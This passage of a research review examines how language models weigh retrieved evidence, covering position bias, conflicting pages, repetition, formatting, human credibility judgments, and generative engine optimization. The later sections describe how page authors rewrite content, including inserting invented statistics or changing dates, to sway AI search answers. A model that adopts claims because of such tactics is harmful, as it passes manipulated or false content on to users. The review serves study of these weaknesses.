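The U-shaped curve also depends on how full the input is. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A context window is the longest input a model can accept. They placed the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and measured two differences:

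> early advantage = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle
>
> late advantage = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

The early and late advantages over the middle were both positive while the input filled up to about half the window, giving the familiar U shape. In longer inputs, the early advantage shrank or disappeared, while the late advantage remained. For example, accuracy at the beginning, middle and end might be 0.80, 0.70 and 0.82 in a half-full window, and 0.65, 0.70 and 0.82 in a full one. The early advantage then falls from 0.10 to −0.05, while the late advantage stays at 0.12. The model is still biased towards the end, but its worst position is now the beginning. *HELMET* (2024) had also found that in long inputs, models often used information from the middle better than information from the beginning.

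This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the middle is a weak position, since some used short inputs and others nearly filled the window. An ordinary search usually produces a short input. Twenty passages of 365 words come to roughly 10,000 tokens, or 8% of a 128,000-token window. An agent that keeps every page it has read could get much closer to the limit.

### Two passages that disagree

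A model that has to find one right passage sometimes misses it because of its position. Position can also lead a model to favour one of two passages that give opposite answers, even if it finds both.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested order effects with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Each model read both pages in both orders.

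| Model | Accuracy, right page first | Accuracy, wrong page first | Answers changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3 8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |

All six models did better when the right page came first, by 11.1 points on average, though the difference for Qwen3.5 was not statistically significant. Page order could change even a confident answer. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3 8B went from a near-certain "Yes" to a near-certain "No" when the order was reversed.

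Because there are only two possible answers, every change counted in the last column either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong. For Qwen3.5, the two kinds add up to 11.4% of questions and differ by 2.1 percentage points, so the model was right only with the right page first on about 6.8% of questions, and only with the wrong page first on about 4.6%. Page order therefore affected its answers even though it had little overall preference for the first page. Phi-4 strongly preferred whichever page came first. It was right only with the right page first on about 22% of questions, and only with the wrong page first on about 3%.

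Naphade found a smaller advantage for the first position using balanced sets of opposing documents from GroupQA. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the documents supporting that answer came first instead of last. Naphade also found that the documents had little effect on this model's answers on average, which limited how much their order could matter.

The type of task explains much of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. A model that gets better at finding information will miss fewer passages in the middle, but when it finds two opposing pages, it must still choose which to believe. The position of the question also differed between the two groups of experiments. Han and colleagues and Naphade put it before the documents, so the first document was next to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues put it after them, and the last position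 was best for Qwen 2.5. Models may therefore favour the passage nearest the question. However, Liu and colleagues found that repeating the question before and after the passages barely changed the pattern, though their passages did not contradict each other.

Han and colleagues used small models (at most 14 billion parameters) and turned off extended reasoning where it was on by default. They also joined the two pages without a label between them, which may have made it harder for the models to tell where the first ended. The results are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would handle two clearly separated pages after reasoning about them.

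The answer's position within a passage can matter too, because it affects what the search retrieves. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained versions of one embedding model on data with answers in different parts of the text. The accuracy of the final answers reflected each version's training bias, even though the same model produced the answers. Training on a balanced mix reduced this variation by 77% to 84%.

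### Length, repetition and directness

A page can be longer because it contains more evidence, repeats the same evidence, or includes irrelevant text. Only more evidence should make it more convincing. A correlation between length and influence, such as the slight one in DRUID, doesn't distinguish between these three cases.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, compared texts with the same number of sentences. They first recorded what each model remembered, such as that a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, then gave it text with a different answer, such as 15. Direct evidence only stated the new answer, while indirect evidence added details such as the title and date of the first episode. The model could choose its remembered answer, the new one or "uncertain".

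The table shows how often four of the six models chose the new answer on one set of questions.

| Text given to the model | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | ChatGPT | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 48.0% | 56.4% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| The same sentence three times | 80.9% | 88.2% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| The direct sentence and two paraphrases | 87.3% | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.3% |
| Three sentences of indirect evidence | 58.6% | 71.3% | 84.2% | 80.9% |
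| The direct sentence and two indirect ones | 69.7% | 83.9% | 88.1% | 85.5% |

The last two rows use slightly fewer questions, but this changed the results for a single direct sentence by less than four points.

Repeating a sentence, which adds length but no evidence, raised GPT-4's acceptance of the new answer by 33 points but did not help with ChatGPT. Paraphrases also add no evidence, but they worked better than exact repetition for all four models. Similarly, Naphade found that several paraphrases of one document could change more answers than several different documents.

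Li and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing works better than adding details. Their results clearly support this for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, but for ChatGPT and the Llama model, one direct sentence and two detailed ones worked slightly better than paraphrases. Directness had a more consistent effect, since replacing one of three detailed sentences with a direct one made the text more convincing to all four models. The details may also have made the text less convincing, because they supported an invented answer and each one added a false claim that a model with relevant knowledge could detect.

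These were texts of one to three sentences with no opposing passage, and all four models are now old. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested length with whole Wikipedia pages and four open models, two of them more recent. Reading five copies instead of one of a page that contained the answer hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B (87.7% and 87.6%) or Llama 3.1 8B (84.4% and 84.0%), but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 84.8% to 80.8%. Repetition could not help much here because the page already answered the question and nothing contradicted it.

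They also shortened all five pages retrieved for each question. Summaries written to answer the question were about 2% as long as the originals, but Qwen's accuracy was almost the same (80.8%, against 81.3% with the full pages). Snippets chosen by matching words were about twice as long as those summaries, but accuracy fell to 60.7%, mainly because only 53% of them still contained the answer. For three of the four models, keeping the answer affected accuracy far more than length did.

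Wan and colleagues' "more information" edit is still the closest test of whether padding makes a page more convincing when retrieved pages disagree. The edit did not raise win rates, so extra length alone did not help, at least for those older models.

### Lists, tables and markup

Experiments on formatting often change the whole prompt. Ross and colleagues cite one in which small choices, such as separators and capital letters, changed accuracy by up to 76 points. That shows how sensitive a model can be to how a task is formatted, but the change doesn't favour one passage over another. To test whether layout makes a passage convincing, an experiment has to change the layout of that passage alone.

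Ross and colleagues changed only the retrieved text. In one version, a model rewrote the prose in each section as a bulleted list of separate facts, keeping the section structure. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original for all four answering models. The lists were about 20% longer than the prose, so the layout could have helped accuracy while the extra length reduced it by a similar amount, but neither effect is likely to have been large.

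Results conflict on whether HTML, the code behind web pages, works better than plain text. *HtmlRAG* (2024) argues that it does, because conversion to plain text loses information such as table structure. *PIXELRAG* (2026) found the opposite when it used raw HTML for both searching and answering. On one set of questions, the search found slightly more of the right material than with plain text, but answer accuracy fell by 29.4 points. The paper attributes the drop to the large number of tags the model had to read. Headings and table structure may therefore help only if most of the other code is removed first.

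The best format for tables depends on the model. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents gave more correct answers when tables were in HTML rather than Markdown, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with Markdown. The type of question also matters. In *MinerU-Popo* (2026), Markdown did better than JSON on questions that did not depend on where something appeared in a document.

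All of these experiments measured whether a model could find and use an answer. None compared two opposing pages that differed only in layout, so there is very little evidence on whether headings, lists or tables make a page more convincing. The main experiments on conflicting web pages can't provide that evidence either, because Wan and colleagues and Naphade both converted their pages to plain text before giving them to any model.

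## How human judges differ

The look of a page matters to people, whatever its effect on language models. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) asked 2,684 people to compare the credibility of two live websites on similar subjects. The study covered 100 sites in ten categories, including health, finance and news. The researchers sorted participants' 2,440 comments by topic.

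The table lists some of the topics, and a comment could mention several. The last column shows whether a model could still find the feature in plain text, which is all that Wan and colleagues gave their models.

| Topic of the comment | Share of comments | Still there in plain text? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% | no |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% | partly |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% | yes |
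| The company's motive | 15.5% | partly |
| Accuracy | 14.3% | yes |
| Name and reputation | 14.1% | only if the text gives the name |
| Advertising | 13.8% | mostly not |
| Bias | 11.6% | yes |
| Tone of the writing | 9.0% | yes |

These figures show what people noticed and thought worth writing down, which may differ from what changed their minds. Visual design was also a very broad category, ranging from colours to font size. The participants took part to earn a donation for a charity, so they had little reason to read closely. Someone looking up a treatment for a sick relative might care less about visual design.

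In a parallel study, 15 health and finance specialists assessed the same sites in their fields. They paid far less attention to appearance than the public did, and more to the quality and source of the information. Citations and references did not emerge as a topic in the public's comments, although Fogg and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis would have found some mentions of them.

People can also be wrong about what convinces them. Respondents to an earlier poll of 1,500 American internet users called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, but fewer than 1% of the comments on real sites mentioned one. Asking people what they find convincing therefore has some of the same problems as asking a model.

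### Shortcuts and majorities

Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, criticised earlier research for assuming that people judge credibility on their own. Across several studies, they and others identified six shortcuts that save readers the work of checking a page. People trust a name they know, a page that others endorse, and a claim that agrees with other sources or with what they already believe. They distrust a page that looks different from what they expected, or one that seems to be selling something. A reader uses the last shortcut when dismissing a defence of aspartame because it comes from the sweetener industry.

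Agreement between sources seems to matter especially when search results conflict. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 factual questions, such as when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out. The results gave conflicting answers for about a quarter of the questions. Crowdworkers chose the answer they thought correct and picked their reasons from a fixed list. Their most common reason was that more results supported it than any other answer. They also often cited common sense or trust in the source, but few chose an answer because it was the most recent.

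Only twelve workers passed the entrance test, and each question went to one of them, so the ranking of reasons may not hold for people in general. The workers could also see each result's web domain, so they could judge the source. Following the majority is often sensible, but works best when the sources are independent. If seven of ten pages copied the same wrong date from one article, they would provide little more evidence than the article alone.

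### The claim that models ignore what people value

Wan and colleagues concluded that models largely ignore what people value by comparing their results for models with "typical results from human experiments", citing a 2003 version of the Fogg study, the Metzger paper and a 2013 study of how credibility ratings vary from person to person. They did not ask anyone to read the passages they gave to the models.

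Fogg's participants saw complete websites and judged which was more credible, while the models read plain text and had to say which answer was right. Nearly half of the participants' comments were about visual design, which the models could not see. The older research also gives only limited support to the idea that people value references and a neutral tone, since tone appeared in 9% of comments and references did not emerge as a topic. Ordinary readers of the same plain passages might also have ignored the added references and preferred a page that directly addressed the question.

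Models do mention neutral tone when asked about reliability. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked them to rate each outlet as reliable or unreliable and explain the rating with keywords. The models often gave keywords such as neutrality, transparency and factual reporting for outlets they rated reliable, and sensationalism, bias and conspiracy theories for the rest. They agreed with NewsGuard, a professional rating service, on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable, though GPT-4o mini also rated as unreliable a third of those it considers reliable.

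The keywords are the models' own explanations and may not describe what determined the ratings. A model might also have recognised an outlet from its homepage. But the results indicate that models probably do connect a neutral tone with reliability. They may use that connection when asked to rate a source but not when asked whether aspartame causes cancer.

### The same arguments, read by people and models

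A better comparison uses the same text for people and models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a mark called a delta to replies that change their view. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same post but only one had earned a delta.

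Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, read each reply separately. They played the role of the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed "their" view. Chen and colleagues compared these decisions with the real posters' using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so a model that guessed would agree with the posters 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178, the highest of the eight models. The lowest was 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, or about 54% agreement.

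Models with similarly low scores could make opposite mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated about 80% of the replies as having changed its view, while GLM-4.7 did so for only about a third. Even so, the models agreed with each other (kappas between 0.19 and 0.55) more than any of them agreed with the posters.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the models'. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature tended to succeed more often, with the other measured features held constant. For example, a ratio of 1.46 corresponds to a rise in a reply's chance of success from 50% to 59%. An asterisk marks ratios whose difference from 1 could be due to chance.

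| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Novelty (few words shared with the post) | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

Length had the largest ratio for both, though longer replies may contain better arguments. Links were also associated with success for both, even though adding references to ConflictingQA pages did not make the pages more convincing to models. People who wrote these replies chose links to support their own arguments, which could explain the difference.

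People were more likely to accept a reply that used different words from their post, while models were less likely to. The models' result resembles the preference for relevance in ConflictingQA, but the overlap here is with an opinion the reply is meant to change rather than a question. The result may depend on the choice of features. In a larger regression with 40 features, this measure of overlap did not clearly predict either group's decisions, although several of the other features also measured shared words and may have absorbed its effect.

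Definitive wording made replies slightly more convincing to people but made no clear difference to models. In the larger regression, the number of hedges in a reply did not clearly predict either group's decisions. Models that penalise hedges when grading answers may therefore not penalise them when judging a whole argument.

The paper contradicts itself on formatting. Its introduction describes the models as insensitive to it, while the abstract lists it among the features they favour. The regression ratios for people and models are almost the same. The models' ratio is statistically significant and the people's narrowly misses significance, but the model regression could detect smaller effects because it combined the decisions of eight models. The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that bullet points influence models more than they influence people.

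### Emotion and credibility

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply's appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded the posters 41.7% of the time and the models 24.3% of the time on average. But only about 60 replies, or 1.0% of the collection, were of this kind, so the true rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 54%. The models may well respond less to purely emotional arguments, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In Chen and Eger's rewording experiment, which changed the emotion in an argument directly, emotion usually made arguments more convincing to models as well.

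The researchers conclude that models give too much weight to credibility, which here includes personal experience, expertise and authoritative sources. Only about 80 replies combined credibility with emotion, and they persuaded 42.9% of people and 49.1% of models. Only about a dozen relied on credibility alone, and they did no better with models (29.7%) than with people (30.8%).

The best evidence comes from the roughly 900 replies that used all three appeals, which persuaded 57.1% of people and 65.9% of models. Even this gap could have other explanations, since some models accepted most replies of any kind and replies with all three appeals were probably longer.

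### Judging persuasion is not being persuaded

The ChangeMyView posters held their opinions before anyone replied, whereas the models received someone else's opinion and an instruction to act as if it were their own. The models' answers are therefore predictions of what would change that person's view, or interpretations of how to play the role. A model could correctly predict that a bad argument would persuade someone.

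The role had a large effect. When asked to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight models became more likely to answer that the reply had failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 20% of the replies, down from about 80%. The observer role also brought most of the odds ratios closer to the people's, though the ratio for length moved further away. A model that answers a question from retrieved passages has neither role, so neither set of ratios applies directly to web search.

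The human data have problems too. A poster who gave no delta to a reply may have changed their mind later in the same conversation. Each decision reflects one person's opinions and background, but the models had only the post as input. Nobody asked a second person to judge the same replies, so we don't know how well another human would have done.

### Labels that fool people

Models can also resist cues that mislead people. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 Americans rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Every group read the same comments, but some participants were told that a human had written them, some that an AI had, and others that the two had worked together. A control group was told nothing about the author.

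People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. They rated the sound comments about 3.84 whatever the label. Telling readers that a human had written the comments therefore removed about two thirds of the difference between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments. The label had no clear effect on ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

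People who saw no label distinguished good reasoning from bad better than any of the models. They rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with a difference of 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. A human label made people worse at this than all three models.

These labels also gave no information about the author's expertise. Models that ignored them might still defer to a doctor or a "verified source", as many did in Kumar and Chopra's experiment. Schuster and colleagues did not give their tables to human readers, so it is unknown whether people would have followed a government label as often as the models did.

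### When human judges disagree

People may not agree with each other much either, so a kappa of 0.178 may not be as low as it looks. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with legal arguments. The study used 15 cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, and the graduates chose the one more likely to persuade a judge.

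The two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.116, which is within the range of the models' agreement with ChangeMyView posters. If both had chosen by coin toss, they would have agreed on about 90 pairs, and agreement on 100 or more would not be very unusual.

The arguments may have been unusually hard to tell apart, because capable models wrote them all for the same side of a difficult case. Averaging over many pairs gave a clearer result than individual choices did. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often (66% and 59% of the time), and the model judges also found them the most persuasive. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, and neither graduate did.

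Human disagreement limits how well any model can score. Suppose that each pair does have a better argument, and that each graduate independently picks it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

> p² + (1 − p)² = 100/180

If the graduates do better than chance, this gives p = 2/3. A model that always picked the better argument would then agree with each graduate only two thirds of the time, for a kappa of about 0.33. A kappa of 0.178 would be more than half of that ceiling. The ceiling can't be applied to ChangeMyView, where nobody measured agreement between people and the replies probably varied more in quality.

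More readers would provide a better standard, but only if they judge by the same criteria and make independent mistakes. If each such reader picks the better argument two thirds of the time, a majority of three picks it 74% of the time and a majority of nine 86%. If half of the readers value precedent and the other half value fairness, a larger group will measure the split more precisely but won't resolve it.

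Models can differ from people even when people agree with each other. In *Beyond Belief*, two people and a model judged the same pairs of machine-written misinformation. In 56 pairs, the model had accepted one text as believable and rejected the other. The two people agreed on the more believable text in 46 of these, but they sided with the model in only 29 of the 46, a rate that could be due to chance. Their average ratings also correlated only weakly with the model's trust scores (0.22). But Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) report in *STATe-of-Thoughts* that model judges' scores for the quality of machine-written arguments correlate with human annotations.

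### Agreement with people or with the truth

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers might need to train models to judge evidence more as humans do, but the result would depend on which humans the models copied. A model would learn to judge evidence by visual design if trained on the comments of Fogg's ordinary participants, but to look for sources if trained on the experts' comments.

Agreement with people is also a poor measure of whether a model reaches the truth. If a person and a model each answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, they can agree on as few as 40 questions, when they never make the same mistake, or on all 100, when they make all the same mistakes. On ChangeMyView there is often no correct answer, since 45% of the posts were mainly about values and 27% about what someone should do. Even for the factual posts, a delta shows only that someone changed their mind,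 and the new view could be wrong.

Where a correct answer exists, researchers can score people and models against it separately. This matters because a model can match people's judgments and still be wrong. In the fallacy experiment, a model that copied the participants perfectly would have rated bad arguments more highly whenever they were attributed to a human.

The best way for people to judge a passage may be *lateral reading*, which means leaving the page to look for independent evidence about it instead of relying on the passage's own features. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes this practice in its review of credibility research. A careful reader of the Medical News Today article on aspartame might look up the original study and see what other researchers thought of it. The models that Wan and colleagues tested could not do this.

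## What page authors can gain by changing their text

Generative engine optimization means rewriting web pages so that AI search engines cite them or repeat their content. For a page to affect an answer, the search has to retrieve it, the model has to use it, and the model has to accept its claims. Laboratory experiments usually cover only the last two steps, because the experimenter puts the page in the model's input.

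Suppose a page claims that aspartame causes cancer. A search retrieves the page for 2% of the questions people ask about sweeteners, and the model adopts its answer in half of those cases. The table shows what the author could gain or lose by rewriting the page. All the figures are invented.

| Version of the page | Retrieved | Adopted once retrieved | Answers swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 50% | 1% |
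| More convincing | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Easier to find | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| More convincing but harder to find | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |

An adoption rate of 50% can at most double, but the retrieval rate has much more room to rise. The last version would look like a success in an experiment that gives the model the page directly, even though it leaves the author worse off.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies and adds an earlier step, whether the engine searches at all. In one of those studies, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. A page's retrieval rate should therefore count every question, including those the engine answers without searching.

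### Where the 40% figure comes from

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*. They gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results for each question, had a model edit one of the five pages in nine different ways, and measured how much of the answer cited that page:

> visibility = sum over sentences citing the page of [words in the sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)] / words in the answer

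They then rescaled the scores so that the five pages added up to 100%. If an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, the page cited in the first sentence gets 35% and the page cited in the last gets 17%.

Without an edit, the chosen page's visibility averaged 19.3%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%, which is the source of the often repeated claim that optimization increases visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and adding references raised it to 24.6%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, and adding keywords from the question lowered it to 17.7%.

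The 41% is an increase in a page's share of the answer after the model has received the page. It does not measure how many searches find the page or how many people read it. The shares have a fixed total, so a page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages, the visibility of the lowest-ranked page rose by 115.1% and that of the top-ranked page fell by 30.3%.

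Martinez points out that nothing in the method ensured the additions were true. In one example, the editing model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots and jobs, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%.

Adding references increased a page's visibility here but did not raise its win rate in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Visibility measures how much space each page received, while win rate measures which page's answer the model adopted.

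### Later tests of the same edits

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested most of these edits, on product recommendations as well as questions. It measured how many places a page moved up or down in the answer's citation order. The table compares some of its results for GPT-4o mini with the earlier ones.

| Edit | Share of the answer in 2023 (19.3% without an edit) | Places gained, web questions | Places gained, debate questions |
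|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 27.2% | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Statistics | 25.2% | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| Fluency | 24.7% | +0.03 | +0.32 |
| References | 24.6% | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| No edit, but page moved to the top of the input | not tested | +0.87 | +1.54 |

Only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and subject area produced a significant gain, all of them in recommendations of retail products or video games. No edit produced a significant gain in question answering, or in any area with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest gain from an edit was 0.36 places, for putting a summary written for the model at the top of a retail page, while moving an unedited retail page to the top of the input gained 2.77 places. The average gain from an edit shrank as more of the competing pages used it, since only one page can come first.

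Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2023 results to the measures used, because a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, since Aggarwal and colleagues also reported a score based on position, which rose with most edits. The studies also used different models and questions, so a gain in one setting may not carry over to another.

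A third experiment had more success with facts that shoppers need. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect, and recorded which version the answer cited first. It ran 252,000 trials, reversing the order of the two versions except when testing order itself. Staying on topic, coming first, stating a price and having a recent date helped with every model. For GPT-5.2, the odds ratio for stating a price was 30.4, so the version with a price would be cited first about 97% of the time in a typical pair. Confident wording beat heavily hedged wording about 83% of the time (an odds ratio of 4.75), and claims with evidence beat claims without it about 68% of the time (2.09). Layout had no consistent effect.

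GPT-5.2 almost always cited a review dated 2026 before one dated 2019, but it preferred the 2026 review to an undated one only about two thirds of the time. The model may have been comparing the dates when both reviews had one. Page authors can easily exploit this by changing only the date. But the two versions did not disagree about the product's merits, so the trials measured which source the model cited first, not which it believed. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing-software company, and turned their results into a checklist for marketers.

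### When a better page is harder to find

All these experiments gave the model its pages directly. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead built a complete search system around 171,003 web pages, so an edited page had to rank high enough to reach the model. The system found candidates by matching words, re-ranked them, and passed the top ten to GPT-5 mini.

Ten ways of rewriting the body text reduced the share of target pages in the top 20 search results by 9% on average. About 16% of the targets fell out of the re-ranker's top ten, and the citation rate fell by 6%. Replacing ordinary words with technical or unusual ones hurt retrieval especially. For example, one rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", which few people would search for.

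Part of the 16% loss comes from how the experiment selected pages. Every target was in the re-ranker's top ten before the edit, so an edit could only push it out. The experiment had no harmless edit as a control, so we can't tell how many pages would have dropped out after any change. The retrieval loss also depended on word matching, since it was 2% instead of 9% with a search based on embeddings.

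Editing only the titles, descriptions, headings and markup increased retrieval by 22% but citations by just 2%. Kim and colleagues increased citations more by also editing the body text. Their method put key names and numbers in those fields and moved the main claim to the start of the body, which raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%.

### Comparing pages on the same website

Chen and Koudas ran the largest study of live engines in this area. Besides the questions about home internet service, they collected answers to 55 questions about business software. Over 90 days, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity produced 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

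A page on a popular website may get more citations because of the website and not because of anything on the page. Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with others on the same site:

> log₂(1 + citations) = level of the website + sum of (effect × page feature) + unexplained remainder

The main analysis covered 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites and 14 features, including how well the page matched the questions, its length, its headings and its age. A feature had to pass five tests before they called its effect real:

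- It stayed significant after a correction for testing many features at once.
- A method that discards unhelpful features kept it in at least 60% of 200 random resamples of the data.
- Its effect remained when a more flexible statistical model accounted for the other features.
- Its relationship with citations rose or fell steadily, or changed direction only once.
- Its effect had the same sign in at least four of five variations of the analysis, such as using only the last part of the collection period.

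Two features passed all five tests, and both measured how closely the page's meaning matched the questions. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations. Pages whose title was one standard deviation closer had 14.1% more, though a matching title made no difference in ChatGPT. Both effects were larger on third-party sites (25.7% and 23.6%) than on the internet providers' own sites, where no feature passed every test.

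Matching mattered most for whether an engine cited a page at all. On the providers' websites, a one-standard-deviation increase in paragraph match made a page's odds of being cited at least once 11.9 times as high.

Consultants often recommend adding FAQ blocks, summaries, author boxes and schema.org markup, which labels a page's contents for machines. These practices appeared to help at first, but no longer did when Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website.

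| Practice | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within websites |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author box | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences across websites were significant, but none of the differences within websites were. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages on the least-cited quarter.

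Suppose a popular website and an obscure one have 100 pages each, and 43 pages on the popular site and 23 on the obscure site have an FAQ block. On the popular site, pages with a block average 19 citations and pages without one average 20. On the obscure site, the averages are 9.5 and 10. Pages with a block therefore get 5% fewer citations on both sites. But when we pool the sites, pages with a block average (43 × 19 + 23 × 9.5)/66 = 15.7 citations, and pages without one average (57 × 20 + 77 × 10)/134 = 14.3. The block now appears to increase citations by 10%, because most of the pages that have one are on the popular site.

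The results within websites don't prove that FAQ blocks do harm, and summary boxes may still help slightly. Zhang and colleagues also found no advantage for question-and-answer pages, which scored about 6% lower than other pages for influence on the answer. They compared pages across websites, so the sites' popularity could have distorted this result too.

### How much retrieval explains

Chen and Koudas recorded ChatGPT's searches in 13 runs on 11 days. How often a page appeared in the search results, and how often it was in the top five, explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT citations between pages on the same website. All the page features together explained 2.8%. When they shuffled the retrieval records among pages of the same website, the share explained by retrieval fell to 0.05%.

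This comparison favors retrieval because retrieval is a step toward citation. A page's text may affect that step, so authors may be able to influence the 32%. The figure means that being found matters a great deal and that the features Chen and Koudas measured poorly predict which pages an engine finds. In the software market, the figures were 30% and 10.0%, and the difference could be due to chance.

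ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the retrieved pages it ranked first but only 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. Some of this gap was position bias. In a separate experiment with fixed sources, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such effect. Among retrieved pages of equal rank, shorter ones were more likely to be cited, and those with FAQ blocks were slightly less likely.

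A high citation count may not last. Across the pages of a website, ChatGPT's citation counts shared 40% of their variation when measured two weeks apart, but only 14% when measured ten weeks apart. If a page gains citations after its author rewrites it, the cause may just be a change in the engine's searches.

The study used small models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, along with Perplexity's Sonar). Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers about internet service. The questions were commercial and came from organisations that use the researchers' monitoring platform. Health questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, may draw answers from different kinds of sites. The results are also only associations, since pages on the same website can differ in ways the study did not measure.

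### Rewritten pages on the live web

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested rewriting on larger models. They published pages for 80 fictional brands, with six versions of each product that had the same specifications and nearly the same price. One version used template text, and the other five came from different rewriting methods. ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok then opened the pages and ranked them.

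One method repeatedly revises a text based on how models rank it. Its version ranked first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The advantage extended to Grok and Gemini even though the researchers had tuned the text with some of ChatGPT's rankings and none of theirs.

The advantage depended on the order in which the researchers listed the pages. With equal prices, ChatGPT ranked the tuned version first for 73.8% of brands when its address came last in the list and for 93.8% when it came first. On Gemini, the figures were 23.8% and 28.8%, whereas random orders had given 82.5%. A simple preference for early or late pages can't explain why both fixed orders gave much lower figures than random ones, so the Gemini result may not be stable.

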